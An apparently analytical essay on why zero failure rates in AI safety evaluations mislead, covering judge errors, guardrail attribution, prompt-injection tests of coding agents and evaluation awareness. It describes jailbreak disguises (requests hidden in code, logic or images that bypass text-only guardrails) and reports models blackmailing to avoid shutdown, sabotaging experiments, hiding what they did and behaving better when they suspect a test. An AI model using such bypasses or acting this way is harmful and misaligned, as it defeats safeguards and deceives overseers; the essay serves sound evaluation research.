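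This is a good reason to distrust a high attack success rate, but false alarms can't explain a zero. Any failures the first judge missed would be among the answers it passed as safe, and nobody labelled those. According to the paper, most attacks fail, so labelling those answers would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. The near-chance accuracy was also measured on answers that one judge had already flagged as unsafe, which are probably harder to judge than average.

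A scorer that reads only the opening of an answer would mark some successful jailbreaks as safe. When Franco read a sample of confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1, about a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing and then supplied the harmful content anyway. One reply declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics as things "to recognise." Tone can also sway judges that read the whole answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

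Adding more judges doesn't catch missed jailbreaks if the judges see only what the first scorer flagged. Franco used a panel of five models from different companies and required four to agree before counting a jailbreak. This removed many false alarms, but the panel never saw the attempts that the first scorer had marked as failed. If the first scorer had flagged nothing, the result would have been zero, however good the five judges were. Franco therefore describes the published rates as lower bounds.

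The result also depends on how strict the panel of judges is. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0% of the flagged attempts, while GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%. Fable 5's overall rate was 4.45% if one vote was enough and 0.82% if all five judges had to agree. In a test with only a few successful attacks, a stricter voting rule could easily produce a zero from the same answers.

### Failed requests stored as zeros

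Sometimes a zero means that the scorer returned no usable judgement. Lam, Li and Lyu (2026), in *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners*, studied how automatic judges score computer-generated 3D scenes. Their software contacted one judge over the internet and stored a zero whenever a request failed or the reply was unreadable. These false zeros made the judge look more erratic than it was. The spread of its scores across different caption wordings was 60.6% with the zeros included and 47.6% after Lam and colleagues replaced them with real scores.

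A zero was a bad score in that study, so people had a reason to investigate it. In a safety benchmark, a zero usually means that no harm occurred, so storing errors as zeros would turn every error into a perfect result. Suppose the mailbox test has 200 trials and the provider's server fails to respond in 60 of them. If the software stores those as zeros, the report will show 200 clean trials and an upper limit of 1.5%, when only 140 trials reached the model and the correct limit is 2.1%. If the account ran out of credit before the first trial, the report would show 200 clean trials for a model that never received a message.

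Dropping failed runs avoids this problem but can make a model look safer than it is. The researchers who studied scheming dropped every run that timed out, which left DeepSeek-R1 with only 11 runs in condition C, compared with 60 for Opus. If elaborate sabotage takes longer than doing nothing, runs with sabotage are more likely to time out and be dropped.

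## Telling the model's part from the safeguard's

A system with a safeguard could score zero because the safeguard is good and the model is weak, or because the model is robust and the safeguard does nothing. Evaluators who run the system themselves can often use records they already have to tell which is the case.

### Counting blocks and refusals separately

Zhang and colleagues tested guardrails, which in their study are mostly classifiers that check each request before it reaches the model. If the classifier labels a request unsafe, the system returns a fixed refusal message and the model never receives the request. Otherwise, the model receives the request unchanged and may still refuse it. No request can therefore be counted as both a guardrail block and a model refusal.

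To count the blocks, Zhang and colleagues searched the stored answers for the exact wording of the fixed message. A looser search for similar wording would have counted some of the model's own refusals as blocks. A language model acting as a judge then picked out the refusals among the remaining answers. The guardrail's share of the refusals is

share = guardrail blocks / (guardrail blocks + model refusals)

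Evaluators can do this without new trials by rechecking the answers they have already stored. It is harder for outside testers, who don't know the wording of the fixed message and so have to infer a block from clues such as response times and error codes.

The study's main example is WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text. Zhang and colleagues put it in front of two open-weight models that accept text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, and sent 100 harmful requests in each condition.

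| How the request arrived | What the guardrail received | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, as a picture of text | A fixed line telling the model to answer the question in the image | 0 | 91 (InternVL3), 36 (Pixtral) | 0% |
| Disguised request, as text | The disguised request | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| Disguised request, as text | The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

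In the first row, the guardrail, WildGuard, could not detect the harmful requests because it can't process images. The software dropped each picture and passed on only the fixed line of text. WildGuard also let through all 200 harmless requests that arrived as pictures, so its decision was the same whatever the picture contained. When the same harmful requests arrived as ordinary text, it blocked all 100.

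With the requests in pictures, InternVL3 behind WildGuard refused 91 of 100, and InternVL3 behind a guardrail that can read images refused all 100. The two systems look almost equally safe from these totals, but the image-reading guardrail produced 99 of the 100 refusals in its system, and WildGuard produced none of the 91 in its own.

For the second row, Zhang and colleagues disguised the requests in two ways. One scatters the request's words through an unfinished Python program and asks the model to complete it. The other rewrites the request in formal logic. WildGuard recognised fewer than a third of the disguised requests, which was fewer than the models refused.

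In the last row, the model still received the disguised request, but the evaluators gave the guardrail the original from the benchmark's files. This can't happen in real use, because an attacker who disguises a request won't send the plain version along with it.

Zhang and colleagues say a typical results table would describe all three settings identically. Their criticism is fair, but the first row used plain requests and the other two used disguised ones, so the rise from 0% to 45% has more than one cause. It is cleaner to compare plain requests as text with plain requests as pictures, where the share falls from 100% to 0%, or to compare the last two rows.

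### Letting the guardrail see through the disguise

Zhang and colleagues call the second row's procedure deployable because a guardrail in real use would receive the same text. They call the third row's procedure granted because the evaluators give the guardrail information it would not otherwise have. They compared the two procedures for three defences, using both models and both disguises.

| Defence | Fall in attack success rate, granted | Fall in attack success rate, deployable |
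|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 38 to 59 points | 9 to 20 points |
| ECSO | 8 to 38 points | −4 to 7 points |
| SemanticSmooth | 2 to 57 points | 4 to 58 points |

The WildGuard classifier helps whether or not it is given the original requests, but providing them exaggerates its benefit three- to sixfold. Attacks succeeded only 1% of the time when it had the requests, and between 25% and 48% of the time when it didn't. Anyone who saw only the 1% would think the classifier was very good, but most of the improvement came from the evaluators' decision to give it the original requests.

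ECSO fares worse. It lets the model answer, then asks the model whether its answer was harmful. If the model says yes, it describes the attached image in words and answers again from the description alone. Under the granted procedure, ECSO appeared to work in three of the four combinations of model and disguise. Under the deployable procedure, none of its effects was statistically significant, and in one combination the attacks succeeded slightly more often with ECSO than without.

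SemanticSmooth's results hardly change between the two columns. It paraphrases the request several times, has the model answer each version, and chooses among the answers by majority vote. It always paraphrases the disguised request and uses the original only in the voting stage. SemanticSmooth cut the code disguise's success rate against InternVL3 from 57% to 2% without any help from the evaluators.

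Before testing ECSO one stage at a time, Zhang and colleagues registered a prediction that the harm verdict would account for the difference between the two procedures. ECSO makes its decision at that stage, and the comparison of the three defences had suggested that the gap depends on how much the original request controls a defence's decision. The prediction was wrong, as giving the original request only to the verdict stage changed the attack success rate by at most 4 points in either direction. With the code disguise, giving it only to the final stage, which writes the new answer, lowered the rate by 18 points on one model and 26 on the other.

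So the extra information replaced the disguised request with the plain one just before the model wrote its final answer, rather than helping ECSO detect attacks. The score was for a request that no attacker had sent. The evidence for this explanation comes only from the code disguise. With the logic disguise, the difference between the procedures was smaller and no single stage had a clear effect.

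The most extreme case involved ECSO and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. ECSO takes its second look only when a request includes an image, so Zhang and colleagues attached an unrelated one to trigger it. The attack success rate fell by 63 points under the granted procedure and by 3 under the deployable one. They had collected those figures months apart, and when they repeated both procedures in one campaign, the rate fell by 11 points under the deployable procedure. That fall was still not statistically significant, and the gap between the two procedures remained large.

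This mistake is easy to make without noticing. One widely used benchmark stores the original request next to the text the attacker sends without marking which is which, and a programmer who picks the wrong field gets no error message. Zhang and colleagues looked for published results inflated by this mistake and found only their own ECSO figures, so it is a risk but is not known to be widespread.

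### Refusals that prevented no harm

A guardrail's share shows whether the guardrail or the model refused, not how much harm the guardrail prevented. Llama Guard 3, another guardrail that reads only text, blocked 81 of the 100 plain text requests whichever model was behind it.

| Model behind Llama Guard 3 | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail's share of refusals | Attack success without guardrail | Attack success with guardrail |
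|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 81 | 84% | 5% | 5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 81 | 89% | 45% | 9% |

On InternVL3, the guardrail produced most of the refusals but made no measurable difference to safety. The model refused 96 of the 100 requests without the guardrail, so nearly everything the guardrail blocked would have failed anyway. Pixtral refused only 14 on its own. The guardrail blocked the same 81 requests as on InternVL3, and this cut Pixtral's attack success rate by 36 points.

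Most of the refusals on InternVL3 were overdetermined, like the prevented failures in the email assistant example. The guardrail got the credit because it came first. If the system had sent each request to the model first and used the guardrail only as a backup, the model would have received almost all of the credit, and users would have been equally safe.

Measuring prevented harm therefore takes a second run without the guardrail. With the code disguise, WildGuard blocked 28 requests to InternVL3 and accounted for 45% of the refusals. But the attack success rate fell only from 57% without WildGuard to 48% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. If the whole drop was real, about 19 of the 28 blocked requests would have done no harm anyway.

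A run without the guardrail may still include a safeguard that the evaluators didn't install. The code disguise succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in every condition, including the one labelled as having no defence. But Anthropic's content filter returned empty replies to 82–93% of these requests, and the scoring rule counted empty replies as refusals. The logic disguise succeeded 47% of the time against the same model with no added defence. Crediting the 0% to the model's training would have been mostly wrong, even though the experiment seemed to have removed every other explanation.

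### What the refusals cost

WildGuard caught every harmful plain text request, but that seems less impressive given that it also blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests and 78 of 100 harmless requests that researchers had chosen for looking harmful. Llama Guard 3 caught fewer of the harmful requests, 81, but blocked only 1 of the ordinary harmless requests and 10 of those that looked harmful.

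Some zeros in the study came with a much higher price. SAGE is a defence that wraps each request in instructions to check it for harm before answering. With an unrelated image attached, neither disguise ever succeeded against GPT-4o-mini behind SAGE. The same combination refused 88% of harmless requests, so its zero is weak evidence that it can tell attacks from anything else. (The harmless requests had no disguise, and the rate for disguised ones could differ.)

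These refusals also need to be divided between the model and SAGE. GPT-4o-mini refused 20% of the harmless requests when they came with the image but without SAGE, so SAGE caused most of the 88% refusal rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 93% with SAGE, but it already refused 79% without it. Most of those refusals came from the model's reaction to the image, since it refused only 20% of the same requests when they arrived as text alone.

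### A safeguard with almost nothing to stop

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a programmer's computer. It normally asked for permission before acting, but people approved 97% of these requests, often out of habit. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default setting for most individual and small-team subscribers. Auto mode checks for injected instructions in what the agent reads, and uses a classifier to block actions that look dangerous.

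Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a prompt-injection test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have done irreversible harm outside the test, for instance by stealing private data or money. The testers also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with and without a comparable safeguard called Auto-review.

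| Models and agent | Attack success without safeguard | Attack success with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% for each model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, with 720 attempts on each, it amounts to two successful attacks in 2,160. The zeros are still easy to credit to auto mode, because the announcement was about auto mode. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar as saying that the company should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta", which refers to the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

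Two successful attacks are too few to show whether auto mode had any effect. If it had none, each success would have been as likely to occur in the runs with auto mode as in the runs without it, and there would have been a one-in-four chance that both occurred in the runs without it.

Anthropic reports the 0.09% and notes that it is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's rate with a safeguard on. The unguarded runs show that the models barely needed the second layer on these attacks, although Anthropic says it included those runs to illustrate the power of layered defences. Its description of the results as "a measurement of the underlying model" fits the 0.09% better than the zeros. Anthropic describes them this way because the test left out the protections built into each company's own browser extension.

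OpenAI's safeguard had far more successful attacks to prevent. Attacks succeeded 137 times in 720 attempts without Auto-review and 42 times with it, a reduction of about 69%. This is much stronger evidence that the safeguard works than anything in the Claude row. But the test can't rank the two safeguards, because nobody ran GPT-5.6 Sol with auto mode or a Claude model with Auto-review.

The GPT-5.6 Sol results also serve as a positive control, a run on a vulnerable system that shows the test can record failures. They rule out the possibility that none of the attacks could work or that the scorer missed every success. This check could have missed a fault confined to the Claude Code side of the test, because Codex is a different program, but the few attacks that succeeded against unguarded Claude models make such a fault unlikely too.

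The gap of nearly 19 points between the two rates without safeguards appears to come mostly from the models. Both agents used the same browser tools from Trajectory Labs, but their other software differed, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort while the Claude models ran at a high setting. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published, so the 5.83% may already have been out of date.

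Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem. Independently repeating the same test would help confirm the models' low failure rate, but it would show little more about auto mode, which would again have only a couple of attacks to stop.

Anthropic's other tests provide more information about the safeguard because they don't depend on a model falling for an attack. In one, 1,053 paid testers each received a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. In another, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier using some of Apollo's findings, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed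 the attacks to find weaknesses.

A safeguard that misses 11% of dangerous commands is very useful, but it would be unlikely to produce a zero on its own. If auto mode had been used against the 137 attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol and missed the same share, about 15 would have got through. This estimate is rough, because those attacks differ from the commands in the test with paid testers, and the scan of incoming material might have stopped some of them earlier.

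### The same zero from a much weaker model

Like the Claude Code result, the zero in the Opus 5 browser test was recorded with auto mode on. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 also gives the rates without safeguards, for this model and three others. The figures below are for models that reasoned before acting.

| Model | Attack success without safeguards | Attack success with auto mode | Scenarios broken without safeguards | Scenarios broken with auto mode |
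|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

No attacks succeeded against three of the models with auto mode on, although one of them is about 30 times as vulnerable as another without it. Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model always sees the attack, so failed delivery can't explain these results. A program then checks whether the attack worked.

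Auto mode deserves much more credit here than in the Claude Code test, where there were only two attacks to judge it by. About 383 of 1,290 attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 on its own, and none succeeded with auto mode. The successful attacks came from 71 scenarios. Even if we count each scenario only once, a safeguard that missed more than about 4% of such attacks would be unlikely to stop all 71.

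The article in The Decoder was more careful than its headline and concluded that only the combination of model and safeguard brought the rate to zero. It is right that Opus 5 alone did not reach zero. But the Mythos 5 row shows that auto mode could reach zero on these attacks without Opus 5's robustness, since Mythos 5 is eight times as vulnerable as Opus 5.

Opus 5's training also contributed, cutting the unguarded rate by 27.8 points compared with Opus 4.8. With auto mode already on, switching from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the rate by only 0.08 points, because it was already close to zero. The reduction credited to the model therefore depends on whether it is counted before or after the safeguard. A developer who builds a different browser agent on Opus 5, without Anthropic's safeguards, benefits from the larger reduction.

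Neither column quite matches the setup of many users of Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test. Cowork always scans incoming material for injections, even when auto mode is off, but Anthropic removed that protection for the unguarded runs. The protection for someone using Cowork without auto mode therefore falls between that of the unguarded runs (3.70%) and that of the guarded runs (0%).

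The test also can't separate the scan's effect from the classifier's within auto mode. Anthropic argues that the two fail independently, so an attack has to get past each separately, but in this test it ran both or neither. The scan alone was much less effective in the computer-use test described earlier, where it lowered the success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11% while the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight. This suggests that the classifier may have mattered a great deal in the browser, though the two tests used different attacks.

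In an earlier set of browser results, Anthropic separated some of these parts by reporting each model's attack success rate with no safeguards, with the old safeguards and with the improved ones. The rates for Opus 4.5 were 8.0%, 7.6% and 1.4%. A reader given only the rate for the protected system could not have known that the old safeguards made very little difference to that model and that nearly all the improvement came from the new ones.

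### What the attacks contributed

In the Claude Code test, attackers had optimised the injections against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not included in the published results. Anthropic presents this as fair because every model in the comparison faced attacks developed on another model. It also means the newer Claude models faced a fixed set of attacks, which is a weaker test than attacks that adapt to their weaknesses.

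The choice of Opus 4.7 could have made the test either harder or easier for its successors. Related models may share weaknesses, in which case attacks that worked on Opus 4.7 should have transferred better to other Claude models than to GPT-5.6 Sol. The opposite happened, which is evidence that the newer models resist attacks of this kind. But Anthropic may have trained the newer models to correct the weaknesses that the attackers exploited, which would have made these attacks unusually easy for them to resist. The 0.09% is consistent with both explanations.

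Anthropic's own coding test used a different set of attacks, from Shade, which had also learned from previous models but had 200 attempts at each scenario. Shade succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios against an unguarded Opus 5, and in four with the scan of incoming material switched on. These results don't contradict the zero in Claude Code, because the scenarios were different and the full auto mode was not in use, but they make it hard to believe that the zero would hold against every kind of attacker.

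Even for attacks similar to those tested, zero failures in 720 attempts is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.42%, or up to 4.1% if repeats of a scenario always give the same result. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that a targeted attack from outside the tested set later succeeded in most of a small number of runs against auto mode.

On the 72 scenarios, the models deserve nearly all the credit for the result, because they would have scored almost as well with no safeguard. Auto mode may have stopped the last couple of attacks. The attack set exposed a large weakness in GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody had tailored it to the models that scored zero, and how much this helped them is unknown. Auto mode contributed much more in the browser test, where the model alone failed almost a third of the time and auto mode reduced the failures to zero.

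Running Opus 4.7 with auto mode on and off would have been a better test of the safeguard in Claude Code. Attacks optimised against that model should succeed against it fairly often, so there would have been otherwise successful attacks for auto mode to stop.

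## Models that recognise the test or were trained on it

A model's ability to recognise a test, or its training on similar scenarios, can help produce a zero. Evaluators can't remove either one and rerun the test, as they can with a safeguard.

Suppose a driver brakes for every speed camera and speeds up again afterwards. The camera works and would catch anyone speeding who didn't notice it, and the driver was under the limit when passing it. The record is clean because the camera is easy to see and the driver brakes for cameras, so it is poor evidence of how the same person drives on other roads.

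Evaluation awareness can produce a clean record in the same way. Let q be the share of trials that the model takes for a test, f_t its failure rate in those trials, and f_r its failure rate in the trials it takes for real. Then

P(failure) = q × f_t + (1 − q) × f_r

Suppose a model recognises 95% of the trials as tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 10% of the others. Its failure rate on the benchmark is 0.5%, so 100 independent trials have a 61% chance of producing zero failures. If the same temptations came up in real use and the model did not mistake them for tests, it would misbehave 10% of the time.

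q depends on both how well the model recognises tests and how recognisable the test is. Recognition affects the result only if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, so that f_t and f_r differ. This kind of zero therefore depends on the particular combination of model and test, and changing either one could lead to a nonzero result.

### How models notice tests

In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user kept stating a strong political opinion, then switching to the opposite one as soon as Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied. The model objected that people don't change their minds like this and wrote, "I think you're testing me." In its September 2025 system card for the model, Anthropic reports similar remarks or refusals in about 13% of the conversations run by its automated auditor, an AI agent that invents scenarios and plays the other characters in them.

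Counting how often a model mentions being tested is an imperfect way to measure whether it recognises tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked the models directly to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as the older models. It was apparently just more inclined to mention the possibility, and the older models may have recognised many tests without saying so.

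Researchers look for unstated awareness in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six open-weight models. For every model, the best classifier scored a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this internal distinction grows with size across 15 models, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The cues that models use to recognise a test may also change with size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that smaller models relied on the prompt's format while larger ones often reasoned about the situation, although their larger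 models were still small by current standards.

Anthropic found signs that Sonnet 4.5 could recognise a test without saying so by exaggerating how it differed from Sonnet 4. A language model gives every possible next word a score. The researchers took Sonnet 4.5's scores and added the difference between them and Sonnet 4's. The modified model identified scenarios as tests more often and earlier, including one that the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not remarked on.

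All of this concerns q, the share of trials that a model recognises. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers have to vary recognition and keep everything else the same.

### Making Sonnet 4.5 less aware

Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests place a model in a fictional company and give it an opportunity to do something seriously wrong. In the best-known scenario, the model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. When Anthropic first published the tests, every leading model tested was surprisingly likely to blackmail, so models can fail these tests. Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action in response to only two of about 52,000 prompts from an expanded set.

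Anthropic used steering to find out how much of this improvement depended on awareness. In steering, researchers identify a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to an idea, then push the activations towards or away from it while the model works. They can find this direction by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another. In one of Anthropic's pairs, one prompt described the assistant as an AI having a conversation with a user, and the other described it as an AI being tested through a simulated conversation. The difference between their activations roughly represents being tested.

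Four of the 14 directions came from pairs like this. The other ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into components that people can often interpret. One component responded to fake or suspicious content, and another to the idea of living in a simulation or dream. Anthropic pushed the model away from each direction in turn. The researchers adjusted the strength of the push by trial and error, because too weak a push does nothing and too strong a one produces gibberish, and they discarded garbled transcripts.

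The main experiment used 100 synthetic honeypots, which are computer-generated scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Two other sets of scenarios came from the agentic misalignment tests. In one, the model could sabotage a competing AI's research, and in the other it could frame someone for financial crimes.

| Test | Trials in which the model mentioned a test | Misaligned actions without steering | Highest rate with steering |
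|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering Sonnet 4.5 along any of the directions made it mention tests less often in the honeypots. Most directions produced misaligned actions in 1–5% of trials or in none, and the most effective reached 8–9%. As a control, pushing the model away from ten random components reduced test awareness less and produced no misaligned actions. The older Sonnet 4, without steering, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research-sabotage scenarios.

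In one honeypot, the model's work involves passing a company's techniques to students, and a compliance scan is about to uncover this. A maintenance window lets the model delete the evidence without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused and said it would be open about what had happened. When Anthropic suppressed the internal direction that represents being tested, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the evidence. It hadn't mentioned a test when it refused, so unstated awareness of being tested may have influenced its normal response.

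### Did the tests measure awareness instead of alignment?

Some readers concluded from this experiment that Anthropic's tests had been measuring evaluation awareness and not alignment. The honeypot results partly support this conclusion. Sonnet 4.5's rate was 11 points lower than Sonnet 4's, and the most effective steering raised it by 8 or 9 points, roughly three quarters of the gap. Anthropic emphasises that the steered model still did better than Sonnet 4, but a difference of two or three trials in 100 could easily be chance.

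The other two tests don't fit this reading as well. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in every research-sabotage trial, so awareness could have affected the result in all of them. But steering brought back only a few of the 40 or more points by which Sonnet 4.5 had improved on Sonnet 4, and it brought back nothing in the financial-crimes test. If awareness alone had kept the model from misbehaving, steering should have had a much larger effect, at least in the research-sabotage test.

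Anthropic concludes that awareness accounts for some but not all of the improvement. This is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much. In the earlier example of the email assistant, dividing credit fairly required failure rates for all four pairings of model and attacks. Here the four pairings are each model with and without steering, and there is no result for a steered Sonnet 4. That model probably recognised some of the honeypots too, so steering might have raised its rate above 11% and made Sonnet 4.5 look better by comparison.

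The 8–9% figure is also the highest of 14 noisy results, so it is likely to be an overestimate. If every direction had a true rate of 3%, the highest of 14 independent runs of 100 trials would reach 8% about one time in seven. Selection can't explain the whole effect, because several directions produced misaligned actions and none of the random ones did. But the 8% came from the most damaging intervention the researchers found, which makes it a poor estimate of the model's "real" rate of misbehaviour.

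Steering may also have made the model misbehave by damaging its reasoning. The model deleted the files without discussing whether to do so, which is unusual for a model that misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that steering may have put it in a state where it took every available action without considering the ethics, or may simply have made it reason less well. The random directions are a useful but imperfect check on this, because Anthropic gave them the same strength as the other components from the sparse autoencoder, while the four directions from pairs of prompts varied in strength. A direction could also combine awareness with something else that matters for good behaviour. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, since none of the paired prompts mentions right or wrong, but can't rule it out.

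An error in the other direction is just as possible, because steering may have left much of the awareness in place. A model can stop mentioning a test and still suspect one. Suppose steering removed awareness in only half of the trials, and awareness always prevented misconduct. A measured rate of 8.5% would then mean that the model misbehaved in 17% of the trials where steering worked, a higher rate than Sonnet 4's. Singh and Chaudhary found that steering small models worked better when they also removed cues from the prompt, so steering alone can leave some of the effect of awareness behind. Anthropic did not remove the suspicious details from the honeypots.

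Anthropic repeated the experiment on a version of Sonnet 4.5 from earlier in training. Steering along almost every direction stopped this version from mentioning tests at all, and its rate of misaligned actions sometimes rose above Sonnet 4's. The final version misbehaved less under the same steering, which Anthropic takes as evidence that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to test awareness. Later training might instead have made that awareness harder to remove. Steering had less effect on both the final version's mentions of tests and its misaligned actions, so the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

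Excluding the trials in which a model mentions a test would leave fewer than 20 of the 100 honeypot trials. Even 20 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, which is higher than Sonnet 4's. No trials would remain on the research-sabotage test. This method would also keep every trial in which the model recognised the test without mentioning it.

Researchers disagree more about what Sonnet 4.5 was doing when it recognised tests than about whether this awareness affected it. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was behaving well in order to pass while planning to behave differently later. None of the components that grew stronger during training had to do with deception or secrecy, although the company describes these experiments as far from conclusive. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. This would be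 much less sinister, but it would pose the same problem for evaluators, because a model that needs the reminder will not get it in real use.

In Anthropic's automated audits, steering mostly made Sonnet 4.5 more compliant. One scenario put the model in charge of mining equipment in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where toxic runoff was reaching villages. It normally identified this as a test and declined to take part. When the direction for fake or suspicious content was suppressed, it followed the goal it had been given and kept production going even after a clinic reported 47 cases of poisoning.

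### Evidence from outside the tests

A model's behaviour in real use could show whether it behaves well only in tests, at least for everyday tasks. Before Sonnet 4.5 was released, Anthropic's staff used versions of it for ordinary programming. An automatic monitor checked about 10% of the model's actions and found no increase in concerning behaviour compared with earlier models. This is good evidence that the model's good behaviour isn't limited to tests, but much weaker evidence about blackmail, since programmers seldom give a coding assistant both a motive and an opportunity for it.

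Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that awareness of being tested is not the main reason for the model's better results. Some of Anthropic's tests use situations that could easily arise in real use and give the model no sign that it is being tested, and Sonnet 4.5 improved on those as well. This is a strong argument for a general improvement, but it doesn't show that the improvement explains the zeros on the most contrived scenarios, where the model most often mentioned a test.

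Apollo Research tested an early version of the model and recorded strategic deception in 0% of its trials, compared with up to 12% for other models on some tasks. But 58% of the time, the model's reasoning referred unambiguously to being tested, and in at least some cases the model was more likely to be honest when it had such thoughts. Apollo said it couldn't rule out that this awareness partly caused the low deception rates.

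Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* goes further and omits the full results of the agentic misalignment tests because the model so often mentioned being tested. The scenarios were many variations on three basic stories, so a model that recognised one would probably recognise the rest. Anthropic disclosed only that the model behaved almost perfectly and that its handful of bad responses may have been misunderstandings.

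The company still had a good reason to run the tests, because a bad result would have been informative. A model that commits blackmail while suspecting a test is at least as worrying as one that does so without suspecting one. We learn less from a good result, because a vulnerable model that recognised the scenarios would have done just as well.

Anthropic didn't apply this caution in everything it wrote. Its *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation, meaning that they never resort to blackmail, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. The claim may be accurate, since Haiku 4.5's bad responses may not have involved blackmail. But a reader who sees only the perfect scores wouldn't know that Anthropic had considered Haiku 4.5's score too unreliable to publish in full.

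### Suspicious models that misbehave anyway

Awareness of the test explains a zero only if the model behaves better when it suspects one, and some models don't. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to remove a model's ability to report on its own states. Each model acted as the project's research agent, and its objections had already been overruled. In 12 of 20 runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the scenario might be an evaluation, more often than any other model. It still interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11.

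Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned an evaluation and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. These numbers are too small to show whether suspicion made any difference, but it clearly didn't prevent sabotage. Recognising a scenario as fiction might make a model more willing to play a harmful role. In the scheming study with the scoring bug, o1's behaviour did not depend on whether it thought anyone was watching.

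Other models do behave better when they suspect a test. Anthropic writes that when models say they are being tested, they rarely take harmful actions, and cites *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (2025) for the same observation. That study also tested whether awareness was the cause by editing the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested, and less common when they added them. Editing the reasoning is more direct than steering because a reader can see exactly what changed, but it can't affect awareness that the model never writes down.

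Awareness also distorts a test less if the model would be equally suspicious in real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. A badly simulated file system is a fault in the environment that the model won't encounter outside the test. But a request to help change a model's values may seem like a test even when a real researcher makes it. If such requests would make the model equally suspicious in real use, q is the same in both settings and the test remains a fair guide.

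Souly and colleagues built a realistic imitation of Claude Code to reduce the first kind of suspicion. Models could hardly tell records of ordinary programming tasks run in it from records of real work at the institute. The best model chose correctly 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But the models could still pick out the scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, so the tasks themselves probably revealed that they were tests.

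None of the four models in the study sabotaged the research. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with reasoning. For a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. The two models had the same result despite very different levels of stated awareness, which is some evidence that awareness doesn't fully explain it. But because no model failed, the study had no positive control. An automatic judge flagged some runs as sabotage, but all the flagged runs that people checked were false alarms, so it's unclear how well the judge would have detected real sabotage.

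### Training on scenarios like the test

Sonnet 4.5 had another advantage on the honeypots because Anthropic had trained it on very similar ones. A student who does well on an exam after practising on last year's may have learned something useful or may still not understand the subject, and the result alone doesn't show which.

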